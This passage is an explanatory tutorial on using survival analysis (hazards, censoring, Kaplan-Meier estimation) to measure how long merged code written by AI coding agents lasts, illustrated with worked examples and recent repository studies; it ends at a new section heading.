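# Survival analysis for AI outputs that fail late

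## Pass rates, survival curves and hazards

Survival analysis is the branch of statistics that studies how long things last before some event happens. Cancer researchers use it to study the time from diagnosis to death, or from treatment to relapse, and software engineers have long used it to study lines of code and whole projects. It also suits the work of AI systems, since some of that work fails well after somebody has accepted it. Suppose a coding agent, an AI system that carries out programming tasks, adds a function to an open-source project. The function passes all the project's tests, and a maintainer accepts it. Four months later it crashes on an unusual input, and somebody has to write a fix.

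Most evaluations would score that function as a success, and nothing that happens in month four would change the score.

### What a pass rate records

A pass rate is the share of outputs that pass a check made once, usually at delivery. An output is any finished work that an AI system produced and someone accepted for use, such as merged code or a mammogram reading.

For code, the standard version is pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts at a problem passes all its tests. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, gave it the form that researchers still use. They wrote 164 small programming problems, with 7.7 unit tests each on average. (A unit test runs a piece of code on a known input and checks the result.) Drawing exactly k attempts per problem gives a noisy score, so they drew a larger number n, counted the c attempts that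 passed, and computed for each problem

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k things from n. The fraction is the chance that k attempts picked at random from the n are all failures. With ten attempts, three of them correct, and k = 2, there are 45 possible pairs and 21 of them contain no correct attempt, so pass@2 is 1 − 21/45, or 0.53. The tempting shortcut, 1 − (1 − 0.3)², gives 0.51, and Chen and colleagues show that it is biased. The final score is the average over problems.

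At k = 1 the formula gives the share of attempts that pass, which is the primary metric in *CodeForge-MA* (2026), a system for generating code in several programming languages. Codex, the OpenAI model that Chen and colleagues introduced, solved 28.8% of the problems with one attempt each and 70.2% with a hundred. The higher figure counts a problem as solved if any of the hundred attempts passes the tests, so a user who wants one working function and has no tests to choose among the attempts will not get that success rate.

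A wrong program can also pass if the tests are too weak. *Is Your Code Generated by ChatGPT Really Correct?* (2023) took the same 164 problems, increased the number of test cases about eighty-fold and corrected some faulty reference solutions. Many programs that had been counted as correct turned out to be wrong, and almost every score fell, by up to 19.3% for pass@1 and 28.9% for pass@100. *A Survey on Large Language Models for Code Generation* (2024) lists security holes, maintainability and readability among the qualities that functional tests don't measure.

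Adding tests catches more defects, but the tests still run only on the day of delivery. The function that crashed in month four may have had a defect from the start, or the project may have changed until the function no longer worked with it. The pass rate is the same in both cases, and would also be the same if the function ran for ten years without failing.

In *Will It Survive?*, Rahman, Begoug and Shihab (2026) observe that researchers evaluate coding agents almost exclusively at the moment of generation. In *Do These Violent Delights Have Violent Ends?*, Xia and Miller (2026) make the same criticism of pre-acceptance checks and acceptance rates, which don't measure what happens after the code is accepted. Projects have to maintain that code, and in an old analysis by the software economist Barry Boehm, maintenance made up around 70% of the total cost of software.

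### Survival, hazard and cumulative hazard

To bring time in, let T be the age at which an output has the event, with age counted from acceptance. The event is whatever ending a study has chosen to count: a bug fix, say, or any change at all. The survival function is the probability that an output has not yet had the event by age t. Suresh, Severn and Ghosh (2022), in *Survival prediction models*, write it as

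S(t) = Pr(T > t).

It starts at 1 and can only fall or stay flat. If a study watches every output up to age t, S(t) is simply the share that has had no event. (Outputs whose observation ends early, with no event so far, call for a different calculation.)

Multiplying the pass rate by the survival function for accepted outputs gives the share of all submissions that were accepted and have not failed by a given age. The pass rate alone is not enough to calculate this share. If 60% of an agent's submissions pass review, and 80% of those have needed no fix after four months, then 48% of all submissions have been accepted and are still free of fixes at that age.

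S(t) is a running total, so it is a poor guide to what is happening at any particular age. For that there is the hazard, the rate at which outputs have the event at a given age, among those that have not had it before. The easiest way in is to cut time into intervals, for instance months. The hazard in month j is then a conditional probability:

h(j) = Pr(event in month j, given no event before month j).

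To estimate it, divide the number of events in the month by the number of outputs that entered the month without one. *Addressing treatment switching in the ALTA-1L trial with g-methods* does exactly this for deaths in a cancer trial. An output that is event-free after three months must have got through each month in turn, so the survival function is a product:

S(3) = (1 − h(1)) × (1 − h(2)) × (1 − h(3)).

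A monthly hazard is the probability of a yes-or-no event, so any classifier that returns probabilities can estimate it, as *Reduction techniques for survival analysis* explains.

The continuous form comes from shrinking the interval. Take the probability that the event falls between t and a moment later, among outputs event-free at t, and divide by the length of that moment. In the limit this gives

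h(t) = f(t) / S(t),

where f(t) is the density of T, the speed at which S is falling at age t. A continuous hazard is a rate and has a unit, such as "per month", and unlike a probability it can exceed 1. Ten per year is a perfectly good hazard. It means that outputs are failing at a pace which, if it held, would leave them about five weeks each on average.

The cumulative hazard H(t) is the hazard added up from age zero to t, or the area under the curve of h between those ages. Its link with survival takes two steps. Since f(t) is the speed at which S falls, h(t) equals −S′(t)/S(t), and that is the slope of −log S(t), with the natural logarithm. Adding up the slope from zero, where S is 1 and its logarithm is 0, gives H(t) = −log S(t), or

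S(t) = exp(−H(t)).

So anyone who knows the whole of one curve can work out the other, as Clark, Bradburn and colleagues (2003) note in *Survival Analysis Part I*, their introduction for cancer researchers. They acknowledge that H is hard to interpret, and suggest reading it as the number of events each individual would have had by age t if the event could repeat. For code, that means imagining that every output returns to service immediately after each failure and that its age keeps counting from the original start. When H is 0.69, half the outputs are event-free, and when H is 2.3, one in ten are.

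People often confuse hazard with risk. The risk by age t is the proportion of all outputs that have had the event by then, which equals 1 − S(t) when there is only one kind of ending. The hazard at age t is the rate of events among the outputs that remain, so its denominator shrinks as outputs drop out. Dumas and Stensrud (2025), in *How hazard ratios can mislead and why it matters in practice*, use a hypothetical breast-cancer trial in which one group of untreated patients has a hazard of 0.05 every year. The group's five-year risk is 1 − 0.95⁵, about 22.6%, rather than the 25% you get by adding the yearly hazards, because each year's 5% applies only to patients who have not yet had the event.

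The gap between the risk and the sum of the hazards grows with the length of follow-up and the frequency of events. A monthly hazard of 0.05 that holds for a year produces a risk of 46%, while adding the monthly hazards gives 60%. With a monthly hazard of 0.001, the two figures are 1.19% and 1.2%, a negligible difference. Dumas and Stensrud note that hazard and risk are generally close when events are rare, though how rare they have to be depends on the case.

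### Two agents with 80 outputs left

Take two imaginary agents with 100 accepted outputs each. Over three months, 20 outputs of each agent fail.

| Month | A: failures | A: left at end | A: hazard | B: failures | B: left at end | B: hazard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 80 | 20/100 = 0.20 | 5 | 95 | 5/100 = 0.05 |
| 2 | 0 | 80 | 0/80 = 0 | 7 | 88 | 7/95 = 0.074 |
| 3 | 0 | 80 | 0/80 = 0 | 8 | 80 | 8/88 = 0.091 |

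All 200 outputs passed at delivery, so the pass rate cannot separate the agents. Neither can a second check at three months, since S(3) is 0.80 for both and the three-month risk is 20% for both. The cumulative hazard at three months is the same too, −log 0.80, or 0.223. (Adding the monthly hazards directly gives 0.20 for A and 0.215 for B. The match with −log S is exact only in continuous time, and monthly steps are coarse.)

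A and B differ in when their outputs fail. A's outputs have so far failed early or not at all. B's fail a few at a time, and B's hazard rises faster than its raw failure counts, because the 5 failures in month one came from 100 outputs and the 8 in month three came from only 88.

Which agent is better depends on what the outputs are for. B is better for someone who uses each output for a month and then discards it, since it has 95 good outputs in that month and A has 80. Someone about to build on outputs that have already lasted three months should prefer A. If each agent's month-three hazard held for another three months, A would still have 80 good outputs and B about 60.

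Real counts this small would not be conclusive. If 80 outputs went two months without a failure, the true hazard could still be nearly 2% a month at the 95% confidence level, and chance alone could easily produce B's rise from 5 failures to 8.

The same problem occurs in medical statistics. *Common mistakes in biostatistics* gives a small example in which a study follows six smokers and six non-smokers for up to a year. One person in each group dies, so the one-year risk is 17% in both, but the smoker dies after six months and the non-smoker after twelve. Dividing deaths by the total time under observation gives a rate of 0.20 a year for the smokers (one death in 5 person-years) and 0.18 for the non-smokers (one in 5.5). The same calculation for the two agents, with each failure placed at the end of its month, gives 20 failures in 260 output-months for A and 20 in 283 for B. The difference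 is real but rather uninformative, because an average rate over the whole period makes A look slightly worse throughout, when A was four times worse in month one and had no failures afterwards.

Clark and colleagues describe a trial of 164 people who had had surgery for lung cancer. Of those given radiotherapy alone, 81.4% relapsed, compared with 69.2% of those also given chemotherapy. Clark and colleagues call these percentages potentially misleading because they ignore how long patients stayed well before relapsing. The median time without relapse, the age at which S(t) reaches one half, was 232 days with radiotherapy alone and 402 days with both treatments, and that delay is much of what a patient stands to gain from the added chemotherapy.

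Their paper also gives examples of conditions that produce typical hazard shapes. The hazard is roughly constant for healthy people, falls for patients recovering from surgery, rises for leukaemia patients, and rises and then falls for tuberculosis patients. Agent A's outputs have a falling hazard, like the surgical patients, and agent B's have a rising one, like the leukaemia patients. A reader who sees only "80 left after three months" can't tell which pattern the outputs follow.

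### How a code repository works

Much of the evidence on late failures of AI outputs comes from open-source software, mainly because its records are so good. A project keeps every version of its files, and the history of changes to them, in a repository, usually managed by a program named Git. A commit is one saved set of changes, with an author, a date and a short message. The commits that make up the project's official version form its default branch.

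Outsiders and AI agents normally can't write directly to a project's default branch. They open a pull request (PR), a proposed set of code changes that the project reviews and may merge into that branch. For survival analysis, the merge is the moment of acceptance, and the code's age starts at zero there. Later commits may alter or delete the code. A revert is a commit that undoes an earlier one. The earlier commit stays visible in the history, so a researcher can date both the change and its reversal.

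Programmers use the command git blame to find out where a line of code came from. According to Git's documentation, it marks each line of a file with the revision and author that last modified it. If an agent writes a line in May and a developer renames one variable in it in July, git blame shows the developer's July commit. The command automatically follows a line when someone renames the whole file. But according to an older Git manual page, it gives no information about lines that have been deleted or replaced, which are the lines whose lifetimes have ended. Finding out when a line was deleted or replaced requires running git blame in reverse or combining it with something else.

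### Three datasets of merged code

Rahman and colleagues started from AIDev, a collection of 932,791 PRs that five AI coding agents opened on GitHub up to August 1, 2025, plus 6,618 PRs by people. They kept active, licensed projects that had received both kinds of PR, so that they could compare agent and human code under the same working conditions. This left 2,802 merged PRs in 215 repositories, of which 1,470 came from agents (mostly GitHub Copilot, OpenAI's Codex and Cognition's Devin) and 1,332 from people. The PRs added 854,139 lines. A line's life begins at the merge and ends when a later commit on the default branch changes or deletes it for any reason. The team used reverse blame to find the last commit that still contained the line, and counted the next commit to touch the file as the one that ended it. They tracked lines until December 31, 2025, which gave every line at least five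 months of follow-up. AIDev attributes whole PRs, and a person may have written part of an "agent" PR, so the team also inspected 325 agent PRs by hand. The agent had made substantive changes in 88.9% of them. *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code* (2026), a later paper by the same team, re-analyses these lines under many different measurement choices.

Xia and Miller selected 182 repositories with sustained agent activity from 2,860 candidates. Each had at least ten agent PRs and ten human PRs, agent PRs in at least three months, and steady recent work. They collected all commits merged between May 1, 2025 and May 31, 2026, and recognised agent commits by the author's name, email address or signature, such as a closing line that credits Claude as co-author. AI-written code that a person pastes in without saying so therefore counts as human. For every added line, their software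 replays later changes until one of them touches the line, then uses git blame to check the result. They classify the commit that touches the line by its purpose (bug fix, new feature, refactoring and so on), using a set of rules first and a language model for unclear cases. Lines from the first week can be followed for up to almost thirteen months, but lines from the last week for only days.

The third dataset does not distinguish between agents and people. In *Mismeasuring the Life of a Line of Code*, Gurov (2026) examined 120 repositories in TypeScript, a programming language common in web development. All were more than two years old, and he picked forty at random from each of three bands of popularity. Their histories contain 588,902 commits and 32.5 million line births, and are long enough to follow many lines for years. Before counting a deleted line as dead, Gurov's program searches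 for it elsewhere instead of relying on blame. It looks first for an exact copy in the same file or another one, then for an edited version with similar wording. It counts exact copies as moved lines and edited versions as rewrites. Each rewrite also starts a new line, and these account for about a fifth of the births. Gurov separates lines deleted with their file or in a deletion of more than twenty lines from lines revised in a small local edit. When he checked the program's decisions by hand, he found that it detects about three-quarters of deaths and almost never records a false one.

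## What counts as an output, its start and its failure

Drawing a survival curve requires first deciding what the unit is, when its life begins, which clock measures its age, and what event ends it. For merged code, each of these questions has several reasonable answers, and the choice can change a result substantially.

### Lines, blocks, files and pull requests

A PR that adds 300 lines can count as one output or as 300. Rahman and colleagues measured the same code by line, by hunk (an unbroken block of added lines) and by file. By the end of 2025, later commits had modified 34.5% of the lines, 44.8% of the hunks and 88.2% of the files in the human PRs, with each PR weighted equally.

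Larger units end sooner because a change to any part counts as the end of the whole unit. If every line in a ten-line hunk had an independent 5% chance of changing, the hunk would have a 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or 40%, chance of changing. The real gap between lines and hunks is smaller, since more than half of the human hunks are a single line and neighbouring lines often change in the same commit. Any later commit to a file counts as the file's end, even if it only edits a function somebody else wrote years earlier, so the 88.2% mostly measures how often those files are edited.

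A hunk's life also ends when somebody edits a single character of it. To separate such edits from rewrites, Rahman and colleagues repeated the analysis, counting a hunk as ended only when a set share of its lines had changed. They knew of no accepted value for that share, so they reported results for 25%, 50%, 75% and 100%.

The right unit depends on the question. Lines of code suit a maintainer who wants to know how much of an agent's code will need rework. The PR is better for measuring how often contributions cause problems, because a thousand-line PR that goes wrong is still one contribution.

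### Birth and the clock

Rahman and colleagues, and Xia and Miller, count a line's age from the merge, so their data exclude mistakes repaired before then. *Between the Commits* (2026) gives a rough idea of how common those mistakes are, using session transcripts from a codebase written entirely by Anthropic's model Claude. In 15 of 105 rounds of code-writing (14.3%), the model introduced an error that disappeared before any commit. Eight of the errors were in tests and four were in the code itself. In the other three, the code change was correct but the tests were out of date.

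The early mistakes also differ in kind. In *AI-Generated Code Issues*, Tufano, Humbatova and colleagues (2026) collected mistakes from developers' shared chats with AI tools and from commits that repaired AI-written code. Unsuitable algorithms appeared 54 times in the chats but only 7 times in the commits, probably because developers rarely commit code whose overall logic is visibly wrong. The merge is a sensible starting point for measuring how long accepted work lasts, but the resulting curve covers only code that people have already screened, so it doesn't measure how often an agent writes something wrong.

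All three code datasets measure time in calendar days, but counting calls or changes to the project would sometimes make more sense. If a function crashes on one input in a million, it will run for about 1,000 days on average before it fails at a thousand calls a day, but only about one day at a million calls a day. Measured in calls, it is equally reliable in both cases. Code that breaks when its surroundings change will fail quickly in a busy project and rarely in a dormant one, where a line may go a year without modification because nobody was working on the project.

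Activity matters a good deal. Rahman and colleagues found that lines in files with many recent changes get modified sooner, and Gurov estimated that a project near the top of his range removes lines at 12.5 times the rate of one near the bottom. A repository records every commit, so researchers could measure time by the number of changes. It doesn't normally record how often a function runs, so only whoever operates the software could measure time by the number of uses.

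### Modified code and faulty code

Both teams treat any modification as the end of a line's life. Rahman and colleagues call that event neutral, and Xia and Miller caution that not every such ending reflects a defect. Gurov reviewed 22 published studies of how long pieces of code last, and 20 of them likewise used one event for every kind of ending. Analysing each kind separately is possible but needs its own methods. Some ordinary cases show why "modified" can't be read as "failed".

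A function that calculates sales tax may work correctly for four months, until the tax law changes and a developer rewrites it. The data then show lines that lasted four months, although nothing was ever wrong with them. In their later paper, Rahman and colleagues classified the commits that modified the lines in their dataset and estimated that about one in four fixed a defect, in both agent and human code. Treating every modification as a failure would therefore misclassify about three in four of these commits.

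Some modifications hardly change the code. In the open-source project lingo.dev, one commit restyled 128 lines written by Devin to pass an automated check. Rahman and colleagues compared the code before and after as syntax trees, which represent code by its building blocks, with names and values as the leaves. Only the leaves or the formatting changed in 111 of the lines, while the shape of the tree changed in the other 17. If only changes of shape count, the share of human-written lines modified in the whole dataset falls from 25.0% to 18.9%, though part of that drop comes from modifications the tool couldn't classify. This stricter rule would also exclude changing a discount from 0.9 to 0.8, which leaves the tree's shape intact but may repair an expensive mistake.

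The opposite case is a faulty function that nobody calls. It never crashes, so nobody fixes it, and at the end of the study its survival record matches that of the best code in the project. Rahman and colleagues acknowledge that code may stay unmodified because it works or because nobody has found its defects yet.

Suppose a test fails an hour before a release, and a maintainer with no time to investigate reverts the most recent change and ships. The next morning she finds that the test was broken and merges the change again. The history now contains two outputs, and the second has a new birth date. The first looks like a clear failure because it was reverted soon after its merge. Gurov's program would also record two outputs, since it looks for a deleted line's successor only within the same commit. A study can instead treat the two as one output and keep the original birth date, but it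 needs a rule for this before anyone looks at the results.

Narrowing the event to bug fixes handles the sales tax example but not the function nobody calls. It also requires a reliable link between the fix and the output. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026), a study of one company, examined whether developers opened a bug-fix PR in the same repository within a week of having a PR merged. They did so 5.3 percentage points more often after AI-labelled PRs than after others, against a base rate of 45.5%. But they also opened a new feature PR 4.8 points more often after AI-labelled PRs, and defective code should not lead to extra features. The developers with AI-labelled PRs were busier in general, and the two increases did not differ significantly.

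Survival until any modification measures how long people left the code unchanged. A team can use it to estimate how much of the code it accepts today will be edited by a given age, but it doesn't measure whether the code was correct. Survival until a bug fix is a closer measure of quality, though it counts only the defects that somebody noticed and thought worth fixing.

### Entry, harm, detection and repair

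*Learning from Past Mistakes* (2026), an industrial study of software defects, defines a fault as a flaw that a human error introduces into something like source code or a configuration file. An AI system can also introduce one. A fault has up to four dates: when it enters, when it first does harm, when somebody notices it, and when somebody fixes it. A reviewer may notice it before it does any harm, while attackers may use a security hole for years before the project's developers know about it. The fix can introduce another fault, with its own dates. Counting bug-fix commits gives only the date of the fix.

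The dates can lie far apart even within one project. *Long-horizon autoformalization of a core theorem underlying MIP* = RE* (2026) describes an AI project to write a mathematical proof in Lean, a language in which a computer can check proofs. The project's records give dates for three defects in the theorem statements. Such defects can let a proof pass the checker and still prove the wrong thing. One went unnoticed for 29 days. For another, an automated reviewer noted the risk before the merge, but the change was merged anyway, and an issue about it appeared 19 minutes later. Because detection came before acceptance in that case, a curve of time from merge to detection can't sensibly include it.

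Researchers can sometimes work back to the date a defect entered the code. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) traces bugs to the commits that introduced them, and compares how often agent and human PRs contain such commits. The usual method, SZZ, starts from a bug fix and finds the earlier commit that wrote the lines the fix changed. The method is somewhat fragile, since switching to another algorithm for comparing file versions changes the result for 6% to 13% of bug fixes, according to research that Rahman and colleagues cite. A more basic limit is that every trace starts from a fix, so a defect that nobody has found gets no date of entry.

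Planting defects gets around this problem. *A semi-autonomous multi-agent pipeline for high-energy astrophysics research with enforced provenance* (2026) did this for a system in which AI agents write scientific code. For its benchmark, the paper planted 65 defects and 69 harmless changes in copies of the code, ran the copies through the system's checks, and then repeated the run with one check disabled at a time. Because the number of defects is known in advance, differences in how many are caught reflect the checks, not the quality of the code.

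Better testing can make code look worse, because in an ordinary project nobody knows how many defects went in. Take two imaginary projects that each accept 100 outputs, 20 of which contain a hidden defect. Project A tests merged code lightly, and each month it finds and fixes 5% of the defects still hidden. Project B tests hard and fixes 30%. In the first month A makes one fix and B makes six, so the measured hazard of a bug fix is 0.01 in A and 0.06 in B. B's hazard doesn't drop below A's until the eighth month. After six months, 95% of A's outputs have needed no fix, against 82% of B's, so anyone who judged the projects by their survival curves would wrongly prefer A. By then about 15 hidden defects remain in A and only about 2 in B.

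Testing before the merge has the opposite effect, because the defects it catches never enter the cohort. So when a project's bug-fix hazard jumps after it adopts a new scanner, the first question is whether the scanner runs before or after acceptance.

### Following a line through moves and edits

All of this assumes that software can identify the same line in later versions of the project. The crudest method tracks a line by its number. If somebody adds a line at the top of the file, a return statement on line 40 moves to line 41. A tracker that checks line 40 then finds different text and may wrongly report that the statement changed.

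Gurov's program goes by the text instead, and its search for a deleted line has five stages, from the most certain to the least:

1. An identical line in the same file.
2. An identical line elsewhere in the repository. The line has moved and keeps its identity.
3. A line in the same file of the same syntactic type (both import statements, for instance) with a similarity of at least 0.6.
4. A line of the same type in another file, with the same threshold.
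5. A line of any type in the same file, with a similarity of at least 0.9.

A match in the last three stages counts as a rewrite. The similarity score is 0.7 times the overlap in tokens (names, keywords and symbols) plus 0.3 times a measure of how well the characters agree. For example, a developer might rename one variable, changing `const cnt = items.length;` to `const count = items.length;`. If punctuation counts, each version has seven tokens and they share six, so the overlap is 12/14, or 0.86. The character agreement is 0.96. The score is 0.7 × 0.86 + 0.3 × 0.96, or 0.89, and the line counts as rewritten.

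Gurov checked the program by hand in two rounds. First he looked up 200 lines in their repositories. None of the 100 that the program counted as dead was alive, but 18 of the 100 that it counted as alive were dead. Gurov points out that this check can miss deaths, because if the program pairs a deleted line with an unrelated new one, the death looks like a rewrite. So he also judged 100 of its pairings without seeing how the program had classified them. Of the 40 rewrites that scored just above the threshold, between 0.6 and 0.7, 13 were really deaths. None of the 20 higher-scoring rewrites or the 40 moves were. Only about one rewrite in eight scores in that range, so roughly 4% of all the rewrites the program counts are really deaths. Combining both rounds, he estimates that the program finds about three-quarters of deaths, with a 95% confidence interval of 64% to 80%.

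Matching deleted lines to their moved or edited versions greatly changes the estimated life of a line. Of the lines that commits deleted in Gurov's 120 repositories, 8.3 million survived, 1.8 million of them in another file and 6.5 million in edited form. Counting those as dead would add three false deaths for every four real ones. The median life of a line would then be 1.3 years, compared with 3.0 years when the program follows lines through moves and edits. A second collection of 167 projects gave a similar contrast, with 430 days without matching and 1,018 days with it. The 3.0 years is probably somewhat too long, because the program misses some deaths. The 1.3 years is a fair estimate of how long a line stays in its original place and wording.

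Rahman and colleagues compared three trackers on the same 276,314 lines. The first checks each line's original number. The second, identity tracking, runs git blame in reverse, follows renames and copies, and confirms that the next commit changed the line. The third is the tracker from their first paper, which also uses reverse blame but doesn't follow lines that move elsewhere in the code. One team member then read the full history of 300 lines without seeing what the trackers had reported.

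| Tracker | Reported modifications that were real | Real modifications found | Human lines reported as modified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Line number | 35.9% | 84.0% | 64.5% |
| Identity | 98.7% | 92.8% | 29.0% |
| First paper's tracker | 93.3% | 96.1% | 32.4% |

Line-number tracking roughly doubles the number of recorded modifications, and about two in three of the modifications it records never happened. Many of these false records come from lines that only moved or from renamed files that were recorded as deleted. Identity tracking slightly undercounts modifications, mainly when a file contains several identical lines. The hand check covered only lines in files with short, readable histories, so all three trackers may be less accurate on other files.

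In this dataset, such errors did not cancel out when comparing human and Devin code. Compared with identity tracking, line-number tracking raised the share of lines counted as modified by 35.5 percentage points for human code but only 28.9 points for Devin's. Yet only nine of the 22 studies that Gurov reviewed fully explain how they follow code through renames and moves.

### Inferring why a line changed

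After a tracker finds the commit that ended a line, researchers have to decide whether that commit fixed a bug, added a feature or did something else. Developers don't record this in any standard form, so researchers infer it, mostly from the commit message. They have traditionally used a list of keywords. Rahman and colleagues built a keyword classifier that first checks for common prefixes such as "fix:" or "feat:" (for feature), then tries 86 text patterns in a fixed order, starting with those for bug fixes.

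Keywords can mislabel commits. The commit that restyled Devin's 128 lines begins with "fix:", so the rules label it a bug fix. In their first paper, Rahman and colleagues found another error, which came from counting the word "auth", short for authentication, as a sign of security work. If the program also searches inside longer words, it finds "auth" in "Co-authored-by", the line that coding agents add to their commits. The share of changes classed as security or testing work then rises from 3.9% to 29.7% for agent code, and from 3.5% to 18.8% for human code.

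Testing a classifier means comparing its labels with a person's, and the usual measure is Cohen's kappa, written κ. It corrects for the agreement that two raters would reach by chance:

κ = (p − e) / (1 − e),

where p is the share of items on which they agree and e is the share expected if each had handed out labels at random, in the same proportions as before. A κ of 1 is perfect agreement, and 0 is no better than chance. In the later paper two people sorted the same 100 commits into four categories and agreed on 76. Chance alone would produce agreement on about 25, so κ is (0.76 − 0.25) / (1 − 0.25), or 0.68.

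Rahman and colleagues compared the keyword rules and three language models with 618 labels by one of the team. The rules reached a κ of 0.38. The language models and their combined votes reached 0.69 to 0.72, about the same as two people reach with each other. Most of the keyword errors run in one direction. The rules labelled 584 commits as bug fixes that all three models agreed in placing in another category, and the reverse happened 57 times. (The choice of classifier can also change a study's verdict on agent code.)

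The models are not fully reliable either. When all three agreed, they matched the human label 86% of the time, but when they split two to one, the majority was right in only 54% of cases. Xia and Miller report a κ of 0.94 for their mixture of rules and a language model, based on one author's labels for 100 commits. That is far higher than the agreement between two people in the other study. However, the two studies used different categories, and with a single annotator we can't tell how much a second would have disagreed.

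Telling from a commit message whether AI-written code caused a problem is harder still. Tufano and colleagues searched GitHub for commits that seemed, from their messages, to fix problems caused by AI-written code. Of the 914 they found, 485 were false alarms and 230 were genuine; the rest were duplicates or no longer accessible. A message such as "fix issues reported by Copilot" mentions both an AI and a fix, but the AI found the issues and didn't necessarily write the code that caused them.

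A commit's label describes the whole commit, but the studies apply it to individual lines. Even when a commit is correctly labeled a bug fix, some of the lines it changes or deletes may have had nothing wrong with them, because developers often tidy up nearby code while they fix something. Research that Rahman and colleagues cite found that up to 15% of bug fixes include unrelated changes.

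## How to count outputs that have not failed yet

When a study ends, most of its outputs have usually not had the event. Gurov fitted his statistical models to a sample of 349,510 lines, of which projects had removed only 26% by the end of observation. (Removal means deleting a line with its whole file or in a deletion of more than twenty lines.) In Rahman and colleagues' data, the lines that nobody had modified had a median follow-up of 218 days. Nobody knows how long those lines will last, but a line still unchanged after 218 days has a lifetime longer than that, and a good estimate should use this information.

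### Censoring and truncation

Right censoring means that observation ends before the event, which leaves only a minimum lifetime. If a project merges an agent's function on September 1 and the function is still unchanged when the study closes on December 31, its recorded lifetime is "more than 121 days".

Sometimes an output's lifetime has a known maximum as well as a known minimum. Suppose a company scans its AI-written login code for security holes every 90 days. The scan on day 90 finds nothing, but the scan on day 180 finds a hole because a library has changed in the meantime. The failure is interval-censored, meaning that it happened at an unknown time between the two scans. Recording it as a failure on day 180 could overstate the code's lifetime by up to 90 days. Analysts often use the midpoint, day 135, which adds little error when the gaps between scans are short compared with the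 lifetimes. A better method is to find the survival function S that makes the full set of observed intervals most likely, where the probability of a failure between these two scans is S(90) − S(180).

Left truncation is harder to notice, because the data contain no record of the missing outputs. It occurs when an output enters the data only if it has lasted long enough to be recorded. Suppose an office starts using ten AI-written scripts in January and begins logging failures in June, after five scripts have broken and been deleted. The log starts with the five working scripts, all five months old. If an analyst treats them as observed since January, S(5), the estimated share that survive five months, is 1, when the true figure is 0.5. The analyst can correct this by counting each script only from the age it had reached when logging began. The five scripts then provide evidence only about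 the sixth month onwards. A list of the lines now in a repository has the same problem, because it omits every line that somebody deleted earlier.

### The Kaplan-Meier estimator

For right-censored data the standard tool is the Kaplan-Meier estimator, which Edward Kaplan and Paul Meier published in 1958. It starts from the product rule for monthly hazards and shrinks the months until no interval contains failures at more than one age. An interval without failures has an estimated hazard of zero and multiplies the product by 1, so only the ages at which something fails matter. For each such age tᵢ, let nᵢ be the number of outputs at risk, meaning under observation and event-free just before tᵢ, and let dᵢ be the number that fail. The estimated hazard is dᵢ/nᵢ, and

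S(t) = the product of (1 − dᵢ/nᵢ) over all failure ages tᵢ up to t.

A censored output counts toward n, the number of outputs at risk, until observation of it ends. It is then dropped from n without being added to d, the number of failures.

In an example study of ten outputs, three fail, on days 10, 30 and 60. Three others leave the study while still working, on days 20, 40 and 50, and the last four have not failed when the study ends on day 90.

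| Day | What happens | At risk | Factor | S |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | failure | 10 | 9/10 | 0.90 |
| 20 | censored | 9 | 1 | 0.90 |
| 30 | failure | 8 | 7/8 | 0.7875 |
| 40 | censored | 7 | 1 | 0.7875 |
| 50 | censored | 6 | 1 | 0.7875 |
| 60 | failure | 5 | 4/5 | 0.63 |
| 90 | four still working | 4 | 1 | 0.63 |

Counting every censored output as a success gives a 90-day survival estimate of 7/10, or 0.70. This is too optimistic because it assumes that the three outputs lost to observation on days 20, 40 and 50 would all have lasted until day 90. Dropping those three leaves four successes out of seven, or 0.57. This is too pessimistic because it ignores the time those outputs were known to work, yet any of them that had failed before observation ended would have been counted as a failure.

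A second way to calculate 0.63 shows that the outputs still under observation in effect represent the lost ones. Each output starts with a weight of 0.1. When observation of one ends on day 20, the eight that remain each take an equal share of its weight, which raises their weights to 0.1125. The failure on day 30 then lowers S by 0.1125 instead of 0.1, from 0.90 to 0.7875. After two more losses, each remaining output has a weight of 0.1575, and the failure on day 60 lowers S to 0.63.

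An estimate from ten outputs is imprecise. The usual standard error is S(t) times the square root of the sum of dᵢ/(nᵢ(nᵢ − dᵢ)). Here the sum is 1/90 + 1/56 + 1/20, or 0.079, so the standard error is 0.18. A simple 95% interval around 0.63 runs from 0.28 to 0.98.

### Outputs that disappear for a reason

The remaining outputs can fairly stand in for the lost ones only if, among outputs that are event-free at a given age, those whose observation ends there have the same later hazard as those whose observation continues. A closing date fixed in advance nearly meets this requirement, because the state of an output doesn't affect when the study ends. But recent outputs get the shortest follow-up, so if newer agents write better code, the right-hand end of the curve describes the older agents. Replacement is different because a replaced output can't fail afterwards.

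The assumption is wrong when outputs disappear from view because their projects are in trouble. Suppose 50 outputs are in healthy projects with a monthly hazard of 0.02, and 50 are in troubled projects with a monthly hazard of 0.20. In the first month, 1 output fails in the healthy projects and 10 fail in the troubled ones. Then all the troubled projects go private. The researcher can now follow only the 49 remaining outputs in healthy projects, so the Kaplan-Meier estimate of survival at three months is 0.89 × 0.98 × 0.98, or 0.85. With access to the private projects, the estimate would have been 0.73.

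Rahman and colleagues lost one project because it was no longer public and another because its history had been rewritten. Their selection rules also removed archived projects, which owners have closed to further changes, and they could not find the merge commits of 359 PRs. All this code is missing from the start rather than censored partway, but the danger is similar. Keeping an abandoned project in the data can also mislead, because nobody is modifying its code. A tracker can also lose track of a line in an active project. For example, Gurov's program counted 18 dead lines as alive, most of them in files that had disappeared.

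We can put bounds on the survival estimate even without knowing what happened to the lost outputs. Survival is highest if every lost output lasts until the end, and lowest if every one fails. In the example of ten outputs, S(90) must therefore lie between 0.40 and 0.70. The shortcut of counting censored outputs as successes gives the upper bound. In the example with private projects, the bounds are 0.47 and 0.87, and the misleading estimate of 0.85 is close to the upper bound.

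Such bounds are too wide to be very useful when a study has lost 40% of its outputs, but they become informative when the losses are small. Rahman and colleagues could not find the merge commits of 190 (8.1%) of 2,346 merged human PRs. In the PRs they did follow, later commits had modified 34.5% of the lines, with each PR weighted equally. Assuming the missing PRs contained source code as often as the others, the true share is between 31.7%, if none of the missing PRs' lines were modified, and 39.8%, if all of them were.

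### Studying only the failures

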